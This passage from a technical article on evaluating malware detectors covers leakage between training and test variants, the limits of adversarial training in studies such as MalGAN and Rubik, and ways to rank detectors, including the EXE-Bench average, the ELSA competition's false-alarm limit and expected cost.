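If adversarial variants are split at random, with 80% going to training and 20% to testing, and each seed file has two variants, a test variant has an 80% chance of having the other variant of its seed in the training data. With five variants per seed, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training data is 99.8%. Nearly every file in the adversarial part of the test set would then be closely related to a training file, and a detector that had memorised the seeds would look robust.

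The remedy is to split the seeds before attacking them, and to keep each seed, its near-duplicates and all its variants in the same set. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) started from 278,316 Windows programs already divided into training, validation and test sets, and counted the files suitable for alteration within each set. When the split is also ordered by time, an adversarial example should take the date of its seed, not the date of the alteration.

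Real attackers recycle known malware, so it is fair to measure how well a detector recognises new variants of programs it has seen. That score needs to be reported separately, because it does not predict how the detector will do on variants of programs it has not seen.

### Test malware in the training data

A more direct leak occurs when researchers alter some of the test malware and add the results to the training data, as Huang and colleagues partly did in the McAfee experiment. The detector is then trained on versions of these programs labelled as malware, which can raise its score on both the unmodified and the adversarial partitions. The undefended detector is not trained on these versions, so comparing the two is unfair even on unmodified files.

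Arp and colleagues advise splitting off the test data early and storing it separately until the final evaluation. If the tester finds the overlap only afterwards, they can remove the affected seeds and all their variants from every partition and score both detectors again on the remaining data.

Test data can also influence the choice of detector without being part of the training data. A researcher may train 20 versions of a detector with different attack budgets, test them all, and report the one with the best detection rate on the adversarial partition. Some of that version's lead will be due to luck. Choosing a version requires a separate validation set with its own seeds and adversarial examples.

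### The attacker's data and the detector's data

An attack program may need training data too. If it is trained on the same files as the detector, it may imitate the detector unusually well. This kind of overlap makes the detector look weaker than it is, while the other kinds make it look stronger.

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, were early to test for it. Their attack, MalGAN, uses two neural networks. One learns to imitate the detector's labels, and the other learns to alter malware so that the first network labels it benign. The attacker knows which features the detector uses and can see its labels, but knows nothing else about it. MalGAN altered only feature vectors, which were lists of 160 yes-or-no entries recording which system functions a program calls. It could add calls but not remove them.

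The data came from 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware. In one experiment, MalGAN and the detector trained on the same 80% of the programs. In the other, each trained on a separate 40%. Both experiments used the remaining 20% for testing.

The detectors flagged 92% to 96% of the unaltered test malware. After the attack, a random forest flagged 0.19% with shared data and 0.80% with separate data, and a single decision tree flagged 0.16% and 2.11%. Four other detectors flagged practically nothing in either case. Separate data made evasion slightly harder, but detection was so close to zero that the experiment could show only a small difference. Separating the data also halved the training data on each side, which could account for some of the change.

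Hu and Tan found a much larger effect in the same paper when they adapted an older gradient attack. They used a substitute network to imitate the random forest and repeatedly retrained the substitute on the altered training malware. The random forest then flagged only 46% of the altered training malware but 90% of the altered test malware. Testing the attack only on the malware used to develop it would have made it seem far more dangerous than it was.

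Separate data is the safer default for a black-box test. Hu and Tan point out that attackers and antivirus companies both collect files from public sources, so their data will overlap somewhat, and the true result should lie between the results for separate and shared data. In a white-box test, the attacker is supposed to have the training data, so sharing it is not a mistake.

### The same attack on both sides

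MalGAN also provided early evidence that retraining can fail as a defence. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse and Papernot, 2016) had described retraining on adversarial examples as a promising defence for Android malware. When Hu and Tan retrained their random forest on MalGAN's output, it flagged 100% of the adversarial examples, including those made from test malware. They then retrained MalGAN against the updated detector, and the detection rate fell to 0%. They repeated the cycle ten times with the same outcome.

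The 100% figure was obtained with no overlap between seeds. The detector had learned to recognise the output of one version of one attack, which did not help once the attack changed. Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *Systematically Evaluating the Robustness of ML-based IoT Malware Detection Systems*, likewise argue that training on one attack does not guarantee protection against others, or even against the same attack with different settings. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) found that adversarial training was the only defence it tested that gave significant robustness, but that it worked best against the attacks used in training.

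Lucas and colleagues measured how well adversarial training protects detectors that read raw bytes, both against the attack used in training and against others. They trained with two attacks that rewrite program code and one that adds bytes outside it. When the same attack was used in training and testing, its success rate fell from 90% to 5%, from 26% to 6% and from 84% to 30% for the three attacks. They also report that training reduced the success of other attacks by up to 65%. Applying the same kinds of changes at random during training, without aiming them at the model, gave no useful protection.

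One of the detectors, trained on all three attacks, came close to the best result against each. This is encouraging if those are the attacks expected, but none of the three can be used to test how the detector handles an attack it wasn't trained on.

To test for that, a tester with several attacks can hold out each one in turn, train on the rest and test on the held-out attack. That attack should work very differently from the ones used in training. Full DOS and Extend, two of the attacks in the table above, both change the old DOS header at the start of a Windows program, so a detector trained on one has already been trained on much of the other. Attacks like GAMMA, which insert material from benign programs, also need separate pools of benign material for training and testing. Otherwise the detector may learn to recognise the inserted pieces.

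Results on an attack used in training still show whether adversarial training worked at all, and they give a rough upper limit on how well the classifier can be expected to do against attacks that were not.

### Rubik

Bostani and colleagues ran the most extensive test of these questions with Rubik, a framework they used to train more than 1,000 Android detectors and run more than 3,000 evaluations over six months. In the version they revised in November 2025, they vary the data, the features, the type of classifier and the adversarial training settings.

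The experiments used two datasets, both with about 10% malware. DREBIN20 has 135,708 benign and 15,765 malicious apps from 2016 to 2018, and APIGraph has 290,505 benign and 32,089 malicious apps from 2012 to 2018. An app counted as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it in DREBIN20, or at least 15 in APIGraph. Two thirds of each dataset was used for training and one third for testing.

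The researchers built detectors for each dataset using two feature sets, Drebin and RAMDA. Drebin has many features, most of them absent from any one app, and they kept the 10,000 most distinctive. RAMDA has only 379. They trained a deep neural network, a decision tree and a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each feature set. The linear SVM adds up weighted features and flags an app if the total is high enough.

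The adversarial examples for training came from four attacks: PGD, JSMA, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid. PGD and JSMA change feature vectors even in ways that a working app could not have, and PGD tends to push the model further into error. PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid make only changes that are possible in real apps, and only these two were also used for testing. PK-Greedy uses full knowledge of the detector, whereas EvadeDroid uses only its verdicts. The test attacks started from 1,000 randomly chosen malicious apps from the test set that the detector had flagged before the attack. The limit on feature changes was the same in training and testing.

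The table gives results for the neural network on DREBIN20.

| Features | Attack used in training | Changes allowed | Against PK-Greedy | Against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drebin | PGD | 50 | 32.6% | 27.6% |
| Drebin | JSMA | 50 | 59.3% | 48.4% |
| Drebin | PK-Greedy | 50 | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| Drebin | EvadeDroid | 80 | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| RAMDA | PK-Greedy | 90 | 63.2% | 31.0% |
| RAMDA | EvadeDroid | 50 | 86.0% | 84.8% |

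The network trained on Drebin features with PK-Greedy examples scored 63.6% against PK-Greedy and 0.3% against EvadeDroid. A study that used PK-Greedy for both training and testing would have reported the best result of the three training attacks compared at that limit and missed the failure against EvadeDroid. Training with JSMA gave much broader protection, even though JSMA produces vectors that may not match any real app.

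Bostani and colleagues call these percentages robust accuracy "gained from" adversarial training, so the figures may measure improvement over the undefended network. In that case, 0.3% would mean the training added almost no protection against EvadeDroid, though the network could still have caught some of the altered apps.

With RAMDA, training on EvadeDroid protected against both attacks. Bostani and colleagues found a large overlap between the features that EvadeDroid altered in training and those that both attacks altered in the test. A held-out attack is therefore a weaker test when it targets the same features as the training attack, even if the two search for changes in different ways.

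### How many adversarial examples to train on

Rubik also varied the share of training malware it altered, from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, with up to 50 feature changes per app. This share is separate from the share of adversarial examples in a test set. Malware makes up a tenth of the training data, so altering half of the malware would affect about 5% of the training files if the altered versions replaced the originals.

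Training on a larger share of adversarial examples often made the neural networks more robust, with little loss of performance on clean apps. The linear SVM also became much more robust, especially when trained on PGD examples, but its performance on clean apps fell markedly as the share grew. Bostani and colleagues recommend starting with a small share, raising it gradually while watching both clean and adversarial results, and never altering all the malware when training a linear model.

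These results contradict earlier studies that found little benefit from more adversarial examples. Two papers could report different results for adversarial training because they used different models, such as a linear model and a neural network, or because they altered different shares of the malware, such as 10% and 80%. A comparison of training methods has to keep that share the same or, better, report results at several shares.

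Performance on clean data also depended on the attack used in training. The SVM on Drebin features had an F1 of 86.1% without adversarial training. With up to 100 changes allowed, it scored 72.6% after training on PGD and 85.1% after training on PK-Greedy. The neural network scored 88.9% without adversarial training and between 88.8% and 90.4% with it, depending on the attack. Realistic attacks are slow to run. Making one working adversarial app took over 200 seconds, and a shortcut that calculated the effect of the changes on the features still took about a second per app, or around 15 hours for one pass through the training data.

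Bostani and colleagues ran each experiment with one fixed random seed instead of repeating it with several, which is a weakness of the design. A fixed seed makes a run reproducible but does not show whether another seed would give the same ranking. A decision tree trained on PGD with RAMDA features scored 58.1% against PK-Greedy with 50 changes allowed, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60. The number of allowed changes seems unlikely to cause such swings by itself, so small differences between configurations deserve little trust.

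### Relative robustness

Undefended detectors differ in how well they already withstand an attack, so equal scores after training can reflect unequal improvements. Bostani and colleagues correct for this with relative robustness. Let *R*ᵥ be the percentage of attacked malware that the undefended, or baseline, detector still flags, and *R*ₕ the percentage for the hardened one. Then

relative robustness = (*R*ₕ − *R*ᵥ) / (100 − *R*ᵥ) × 100.

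If training raises detection from 20% to 60%, the gain is 40 points out of a possible 80, so relative robustness is 50%. Raising it from 80% to 90% also gives 50%, because the gain is 10 points out of a possible 20. When all the seeds are malware that the detector flagged before the attack, 100 − *R* is the attack success rate, and the formula becomes

relative robustness = (1 − ASR after training / ASR before training) × 100.

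Lucas and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the number of successful attacks by 94%, 77% and 64% for the three familiar attacks they tested.

Relative robustness doesn't show how many attacks still succeed. In the invented example, both detectors score 50%, but one still misses 40% of the attacked malware and the other 10%. In the Lucas results, the detectors with scores of 94% and 77% have nearly the same ASR, 5% and 6%, because the second attack was much weaker to begin with. The measure is also unstable when the baseline is already good. If the share of attacked malware detected falls from 98% to 97%, relative robustness is −50%, even though only one more attack in a hundred succeeds.

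Like the ASR, relative robustness leaves out malware that the detector missed before the attack. It also does not count any false alarms that the training caused. It is suited to its intended purpose of measuring how much adversarial training helps under different conditions, but someone choosing a detector needs the robust detection rate, the TPR and the FPR.

### Learning the marks of alteration

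Most studies of adversarial training alter only malware. Every altered file in the training data is then labeled "malware", so a detector can learn to flag any file that shows traces of the alteration, whether or not the program is harmful. If the test set also contains altered malware but no altered benign files, a detector that does this gets a perfect score on the adversarial partition.

Arp and colleagues call such shortcuts spurious correlations. In their experiment with Drebin, the benign apps came from Google Play and the malware came from Chinese markets. Google Play's web address became one of the five features that counted most towards a benign verdict, which means the detector had partly learned where apps came from.

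Altered benign files reveal the shortcut. The tester takes benign files from the test set, alters them in the same way as the malware and compares the FPR before and after. A useful summary is

detection rate on altered malware − FPR on equally altered benign files.

If the difference is near zero, the detector cannot tell altered malware from altered benign software, however high its detection rate.

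Abusnaina and colleagues ran this kind of control on malware detectors for Internet of Things devices. They had 3,000 malicious and 2,295 benign programs, and altered both groups by packing and other methods. The detectors had not been trained on adversarial examples. The table shows four of the 27 combinations of features and model.

| Features and model | Malware flagged: original | Malware flagged: packed | Benign flagged: original | Benign flagged: packed | Difference when packed |
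|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text strings, neural network | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 0 points |
| Greyscale image, random forest | 100% | 96.7% | 0.4% | 97.6% | −1 point |
| Byte frequencies, logistic regression | 99.7% | 86.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 84 points |
| Section table, logistic regression | 100% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% | 35 points |

When the test set includes packed benign files as well as packed malware, the third detector is by far the best of the four on packed programs, and the first is useless. Testing on packed malware alone would make the first look perfect and the third look damaged. Nineteen of the 27 combinations passed at least 86% of the original benign files but less than 7% of the packed ones.

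Abusnaina and colleagues conclude that these detectors treat packing itself as malicious. The benign programs may have contributed to this result. The researchers compiled all of them from source code on GitHub, so the detectors may have learned to flag anything that did not look freshly compiled.

By contrast, 61 of the 64 commercial engines flagged none of the packed benign programs, but many detected much less of the malware after it was altered. One engine's detection rate fell from 99.5% to 34.7%. For some engines, the absence of false positives means little, because 19 of the engines flagged less than 3% of the malware even before it was altered.

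Marks of alteration can sometimes be a legitimate signal for detecting malware. Salman and colleagues found that large changes to a program can reveal the technique used to make them, and it makes sense for a defender to use a trace that only attack tools leave. Arp and colleagues accept that a spurious correlation in one setting may be a valid signal in another, and advise defining the detector's purpose in advance. But legitimate developers also pack and otherwise transform their programs. The FPR on altered benign files measures how often the detector mistakes such programs for malware, and a test on a held-out attack shows whether it still detects malware when the traces change.

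Many attacks stop as soon as a file scores below the threshold. Most benign files start there, so such an attack would leave most benign controls unaltered. To make the controls comparable, the tester can instead record the changes made to each malware file and apply the same kind and amount of change to a benign one.

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) adapts attack programs to make benign files look malicious. It uses the altered files to measure how easily an attacker can cause false alarms. These files would be too harsh as controls for the shortcut, because the attack is designed to make classifiers label them as malware.

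In the test set that Lucas and colleagues used, 62% of the malware but only 28% of the benign files met the conditions for alteration, which included being unpacked and being classified correctly with high confidence. Most of the benign files therefore could not serve as controls, and the FPR on altered benign files should be compared with the FPR on the same files before alteration, not with the FPR on the whole benign partition. If the tester also adds altered benign files to the training data, so that alteration no longer predicts the label, those files have to be different from the ones in the test.

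## Turning results by partition into a fair ranking

Separate results for benign files, unmodified malware and adversarial examples often don't determine which of two detectors should rank higher, because one raises fewer false alarms and the other catches more altered malware. Ranking them requires deciding how much each result counts and testing both detectors under the same conditions.

| Condition | Hold equal | Disclose |
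|---|---|---|
| Training data | Files and cut-off date | Malware share, any adversarial examples used |
| Benign files and unmodified malware | The files themselves | Sources, dates, labelling rule, size of each partition |
| Threshold | The rule, usually one target FPR on separate benign files | The FPR each detector actually reached |
| Seeds | One sample, drawn before any verdicts | How many seeds each detector flagged before the attack |
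| Attacks and budgets | Attacks, limits and attacker's knowledge | Any detector that faced only transferred files |
| Failed attempts | One counting rule for all detectors | Number of unfinished, unchanged or broken files |

Disclosure does not make results on different test files comparable. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) re-examined published Android detectors and built a crude one that looks only at an app's package name, the identifier its developer gives it. Under the same set-up, the crude detector did about as well as the published ones and sometimes better. They call comparisons of reported accuracy "practically meaningless" unless the detectors are run on exactly the same apps.

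Once the conditions match, there are three main ways to turn several results into one ranking: average them, set a limit on one and rank by another, or convert them all into an expected cost.

### A single average: EXE-Bench

Ponte and colleagues built EXE-Bench because published evaluations of Windows detectors differed in their data, thresholds and attacks. Their 30 detectors are the EMBER decision trees, five neural networks and 24 "certifiable" variants of four of those networks. A certifiable detector classifies many partial or randomly altered copies of a file and takes a majority vote, so its developers can prove that small enough changes cannot alter the verdict. All 30 were trained on the same 80% of 749,986 programs from the 2017 EMBER data, with 10% kept for validation and 10% for testing.

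Each detector receives four marks between 0 and 1:

- Performance is the F1 on the test set, at a threshold set for an FPR of 1%.
- Stability is the average F1 over ten later periods, from January 2019 to April 2022, weighted by the number of files in each.
- Robustness is the area under the curve of detection rate against attack budget.
- Speed is e^(−*t*), where *t* is the average time in seconds to classify a file without a graphics processor.

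The overall score is their plain average:

score = (performance + stability + robustness + speed) / 4.

For the robustness mark, the researchers took 5,000 unpacked programs from the EMBER test set and altered them with three kinds of attack, one of them in several strengths. If *D* is the set of altered files, failed attempts included, *x*ᵢ an original and *x*ᵢ′ its altered version, the detection rate at budget ε is

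DR(ε) = (1 / |*D*|) × (number of files in *D* that the detector flags and for which *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ′) ≤ ε).

Here *d* is the number of bytes one must insert, delete or replace to turn one file into the other. If *D* were one fixed set, this rate could only rise as ε grew, because a larger budget allows more files. The formula makes sense only if *D* contains just the files made within the budget ε, which is how the accompanying text describes it.

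The budget axis extends to the largest alteration that any attack made against any detector, which is megabytes in size. If that maximum were 4 MB, alterations of up to 4,096 bytes would occupy about a thousandth of the axis. The score therefore mostly reflects resistance to very large insertions, and adding an attack that makes even larger alterations would rescale every detector's score.

Five of the 30 results show how the average works:

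| Detector | Performance | Stability | Robustness | Speed | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EMBER decision trees | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18 (greyscale images) | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| BBDnn with random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

On performance alone, MalConv would tie with the decision trees, but averaging all four marks puts the decision trees first. Their lead is fairly secure because they have the top marks among all 30 detectors for performance, stability and robustness. With those three marks weighted equally, BBDnn would overtake them only if speed counted for more than about 30% of the score.

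Further down, the order depends heavily on speed. The last detector in the table classifies 100 copies of each file, each with different bytes deleted at random, and takes a vote of the results. It ranks below ResNet18 even though it beats it on three of the four marks, with a very large margin on robustness. Ponte and colleagues ranked the detectors again with each mark removed in turn. Removing speed moved this detector from 22nd place to 4th, while removing stability moved no detector by more than six places.

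The unit of time also affects the ranking. The detector's speed mark of 0.05 corresponds to about three seconds per file. If the formula counted minutes instead of seconds, it would get 0.95 for speed and 0.78 overall, which would again put it fourth. Ponte and colleagues also publish each detector's average rank over the four marks, and by that measure the detector ties with MalConv for eighth place.

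The four marks also differ in influence, even with equal weights. Performance hardly separates the detectors, because 26 of the 30 score between 0.91 and 0.99, while robustness scores range from 0.01 to 0.80 and speed scores from 0.01 to 0.99. Within the stability mark, the last period has 43% of the weight because it contains 18,864 of the 43,504 files.

The certifiable detectors were exempt from two of the common conditions. One exemption was that their threshold was not set for an FPR of 1%, because changing the vote could invalidate the proof. Ponte and colleagues expect F1 to account for any extra false alarms, but it does so only weakly on these data, where about 53% of the files are malware. For a detector that flags 95% of the malware, an increase in FPR from 1% to 5% would lower F1 from 0.970 to 0.953 and the overall score by 0.004.

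The second exception is that these detectors were tested only on transferred files, because direct attacks would have taken too long, so their robustness scores are probably too high. All six certifiable variants of BBDnn still scored lower on robustness than BBDnn itself, and the easier test makes that finding stronger. The variants of two other networks scored higher than the originals in most cases, but this finding is weaker because some or all of the gain may come from the easier test.

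BBDnn's score also calls for caution, because much of the inserted material may lie beyond the part of a file that the model processes. An attack designed around this limit might succeed more often. Ponte and colleagues also left adversarially trained detectors out of the benchmark because training them would have taken too long.

An average is useful to someone who needs to narrow a long list of detectors to a few and also cares about things no partition measures, such as speed. But high scores on some partitions can offset a low score on another. ResNet18 detects almost no altered malware and still ranks above 11 other detectors, so the four separate scores are more useful than their average.

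### A limit on false alarms, then a ranking: the ELSA competition

Some shortfalls should not be offset by better results elsewhere. A company that cannot tolerate an FPR above 1% cannot use a detector with an FPR of 5%, however robust it is. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues set such a limit in the Android malware competition that DeepTrust won. They organised it for ELSA, an EU research project on safe and secure AI, at the SaTML conference in April 2025.

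The competition had three tracks, which teams could enter separately. The first tested attacks on feature vectors, the second tested attacks on actual apps, and the third measured how detectors decline over time. According to the rules published by ELSA, entrants could train only on the 75,000 apps provided, all from 2017 to 2019. They could not use signatures or lists of known files, or run the apps to extract features. The test apps for the first two tracks dated from January 2020 to June 2022. An app counted as benign if no antivirus engine flagged it and as malware if at least ten did.

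The 1% limit on the FPR applied to the first two tracks, in which the organisers' code generated new attacks against each qualifying detector. In the first track, the attacker knew the features, could query the detector without limit and saw its scores, but could make only changes that should leave a real app working. Detectors were ranked by their TPR at 100 changed features. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that ties were broken by the TPR at 50 changes, then at 25, then at none, and finally by the FPR.

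The table gives their results for the first track. SAdvNet is one of the networks inside DeepTrust. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also tested it alone, but it was not an entry.

| Detector | FPR | TPR, no attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
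| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| SAdvNet (over the limit) | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |

Without an attack, Drebin and DeepTrust score almost the same. Under an attack with 100 changes, Drebin detects none of the malware, while DeepTrust detects a fifth of it, 3.7 times as much as the runner-up. The figures under attack are robust detection rates.

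However, with a fixed limit, a small difference in FPR can decide whether an entrant is ranked at all. SAdvNet was excluded for its FPR but would have come second under a limit of 2%. DeepTrust raised 49 false alarms on the 5,000 benign apps, and the rules allowed 50. The 95% confidence interval for its FPR runs from about 0.7% to 1.3%, so the test does not establish that its true rate is below 1%. Entrants also had the benign apps used for the check and knew that all of them were benign, so they could have tuned a threshold on them. This would violate the spirit of the rule restricting training to the training set, but it would be difficult to detect from the submitted results.

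Below the limit, false positives counted only as a last tie-break. DeepTrust's false positive rate (FPR) was close to the limit, while Drebin's was about a third of it. Some of DeepTrust's lead may therefore come from a looser threshold, but probably not most of it, because its lead over SVM-CB, which had an FPR of 0.82%, is large. Setting every detector to the same FPR before the attack would show how much the threshold contributed.

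The same issue affects the evidence for how DeepTrust works. It chains two neural networks, one with strong and one with weak adversarial training. An app can get a benign verdict only if both networks score it low enough, and an anomaly detector helps decide borderline cases. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that fooling dissimilar networks in sequence is harder for an attacker than lowering the average of their scores. In one of their tests, an adversarially trained network flagged 31.4% of the malware after 25 changes. Chaining it with an ordinary network raised this to 40.1%, while averaging the two scores lowered it to 21.3%. But the FPRs rose and fell with the detection rates, at 1.1%, 1.7% and 0.5% respectively. Another pair gives better support, because after 50 changes the chain flagged more malware than the single network (21.1% against 17.6%) with a lower FPR (1.2% against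 1.6%).

The first track ranked detectors by their TPR under the strongest attack and used the TPR without an attack only to break ties. A detector that flagged only 20% of malware, attacked or not, would therefore have won, ahead of DeepTrust's 19.9%. Requiring a minimum TPR on unmodified malware, alongside the maximum FPR, would exclude such a detector.

The ranking also holds only for the attack used. In the first track, C-PCT caught three of the 1,250 apps at 100 changes. In the second, where the attacker altered actual apps without knowing the detector, it had the best result of the official entries. DeepTrust did better on that test, but not as an official entry. In the third track, which had no FPR limit and ranked detectors by their average F1 over four periods, Drebin came first with 0.793, DeepTrust second with 0.782 and C-PCT last with 0.616. Sotgiu and colleagues kept the tracks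 separate, so they didn't have to decide how to weigh robustness against stability.

Setting a limit and then ranking the classifiers that meet it works best when the limit comes from outside the test, such as the number of alarms a company's staff can investigate. This method doesn't require an estimate of how common attacks are, but it gives no way to weigh a small gain under attack against a loss on ordinary malware.

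### Expected cost under a stated mix

That weighing is possible if someone is willing to state how often each kind of file occurs and how much each error costs. Let π_B, π_M and π_A be the shares of benign files, unmodified malware and adversarial examples among the files a detector will scan. Let *c*_B be the cost of a false alarm, *c*_M and *c*_A the costs of missing each kind of malware, and *R* the detection rate on adversarial examples. The expected cost per file is

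cost = π_B × *c*_B × FPR + π_M × *c*_M × (1 − TPR) + π_A × *c*_A × (1 − *R*).

Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, use a formula of the same form for voice authentication, where a system must accept the right speaker and reject both other people and faked speech. They stress that the shares are assumptions about the application and do not depend on the number of recordings in the test set. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, makes the same point about expected cost in general. As with precision, the tester can put realistic shares into the formula without discarding files.

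Accuracy is the special case in which all errors are equally harmful and the shares are those of the test set. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) concludes that accuracy is meaningful only when the harms from different errors are balanced, the share of positive cases is stable and the people concerned agree on the trade-offs.

As an example, the next table uses the ELSA rates from the first track with 100 changes and gives the loss from scanning 10,000 files, of which 9,900 are benign. A false alarm adds 1 unit of loss. The last column shows the lower loss of two trivial detectors, one that flags every file and one that flags none.

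| Unmodified malware | Adversarial examples | Cost of a miss | Drebin | SecSVM | DeepTrust | Best trivial detector |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 | 10 | 1 | 66 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 340 | 360 | 372 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 649 | 640 | 606 | 1,000 |
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 3,080 | 3,207 | 2,849 | 9,900 |

In the second row, for example, DeepTrust raises 97 false alarms and misses 19.5 unmodified and 8 adversarial samples on average, for a cost of 97 + 10 × 27.5 = 372. Drebin misses three more samples but raises 61 fewer false alarms.

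The first two rows reverse the competition order of these detectors. A plain average of the TPR, the detection rate under attack, and the share of benign files passed would preserve that order, because a difference of 0.6 percentage points in the FPR barely changes the average. When 99% of files are benign, that difference accounts for most of the gap in errors between DeepTrust and Drebin.

When a miss costs 10 units and 1% of files are malicious, DeepTrust has the lowest cost of the three once more than about 27% of the malware is adversarial. SecSVM, the runner-up in the competition, never has the lowest cost at these costs per error. SVM-CB cannot have a lower cost than SecSVM under any assumptions, because it has more false alarms, the same TPR and a lower detection rate under attack. First removing classifiers that, like SVM-CB, are no better than another on any measure shortens the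 list without assuming any costs.

If a miss is more than about 59 times as harmful as a false alarm, DeepTrust's errors do less total harm than Drebin's even when nobody alters any malware. That threshold is uncertain because it depends on a TPR difference of 13 apps out of 1,250.

Ferrer recommends dividing the cost by that of the best trivial detector. A result above 1 means the user would be better off ignoring the detector. In the first row, DeepTrust scores 1.25, so at those costs a company would do better to flag nothing. DeepTrust's threshold is too loose for a setting where malware is rare and a miss costs no more than a false alarm, but that does not make DeepTrust a bad detector.

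The formula seems to need six guesses, but the order of the detectors depends on only two numbers. Dividing the cost by π_B × *c*_B leaves

FPR + *u*(1 − TPR) + *v*(1 − *R*),

where *u* = π_M*c*_M / (π_B*c*_B) and *v* = π_A*c*_A / (π_B*c*_B). Doubling the number of adversarial examples has the same effect on *v* as doubling the cost of missing one. A tester can therefore plot *u* against *v* and mark which detector is cheapest in each region, and readers can look up their own case.

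Shim and colleagues show that changing the assumed mix can change a ranking on real data. They weighted accepting the wrong speaker ten times as heavily as rejecting the right one. With faked speech at 5% of attempts, one system had a normalised cost of 0.022 and another 0.027. With faked speech at 1%, the costs were 0.058 and 0.042, so the second system ranked first. The first system was better at rejecting fakes, and the second was better at telling real speakers apart. Each threshold was chosen on the test data to minimise the cost, so costs in use would probably be higher.

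They also advise against using a popular error rate that pools fakes with ordinary impostors, because it depends on the composition of the test set, as pooled accuracy does.

The cost formula may need more than one term for adversarial examples. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) models test data as a mixture of manipulated and untouched samples, and allows for several kinds of manipulation at once. In the cost formula, each attack would have its own share and detection rate. C-PCT caught 0.2% of the malware in one track and 35.8% in the other, so for it the assumed mix of attacks could matter more than the total share of adversarial examples.

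Expected cost is the best way to use results by partition when an organisation knows roughly what its errors cost, because anyone can see and change the assumptions. If the costs are invented, it can make a guess look like a measurement. Reporting the range of assumptions under which each detector has the lowest expected cost reduces that risk.

A detector can have a low total cost and still have an FPR that nobody would tolerate, since enough detections will offset any number of false alarms. Setting an FPR limit first, and comparing costs only among the detectors that meet it, prevents this. Suppose a company can investigate at most 50 false alarms per 10,000 files. DeepTrust, with 97 at its competition threshold, would be excluded even in the last two rows of the table, where it has the lowest total cost. Its developers could raise the threshold to meet the limit, but they would then have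 to measure the TPR again and rerun the attack.
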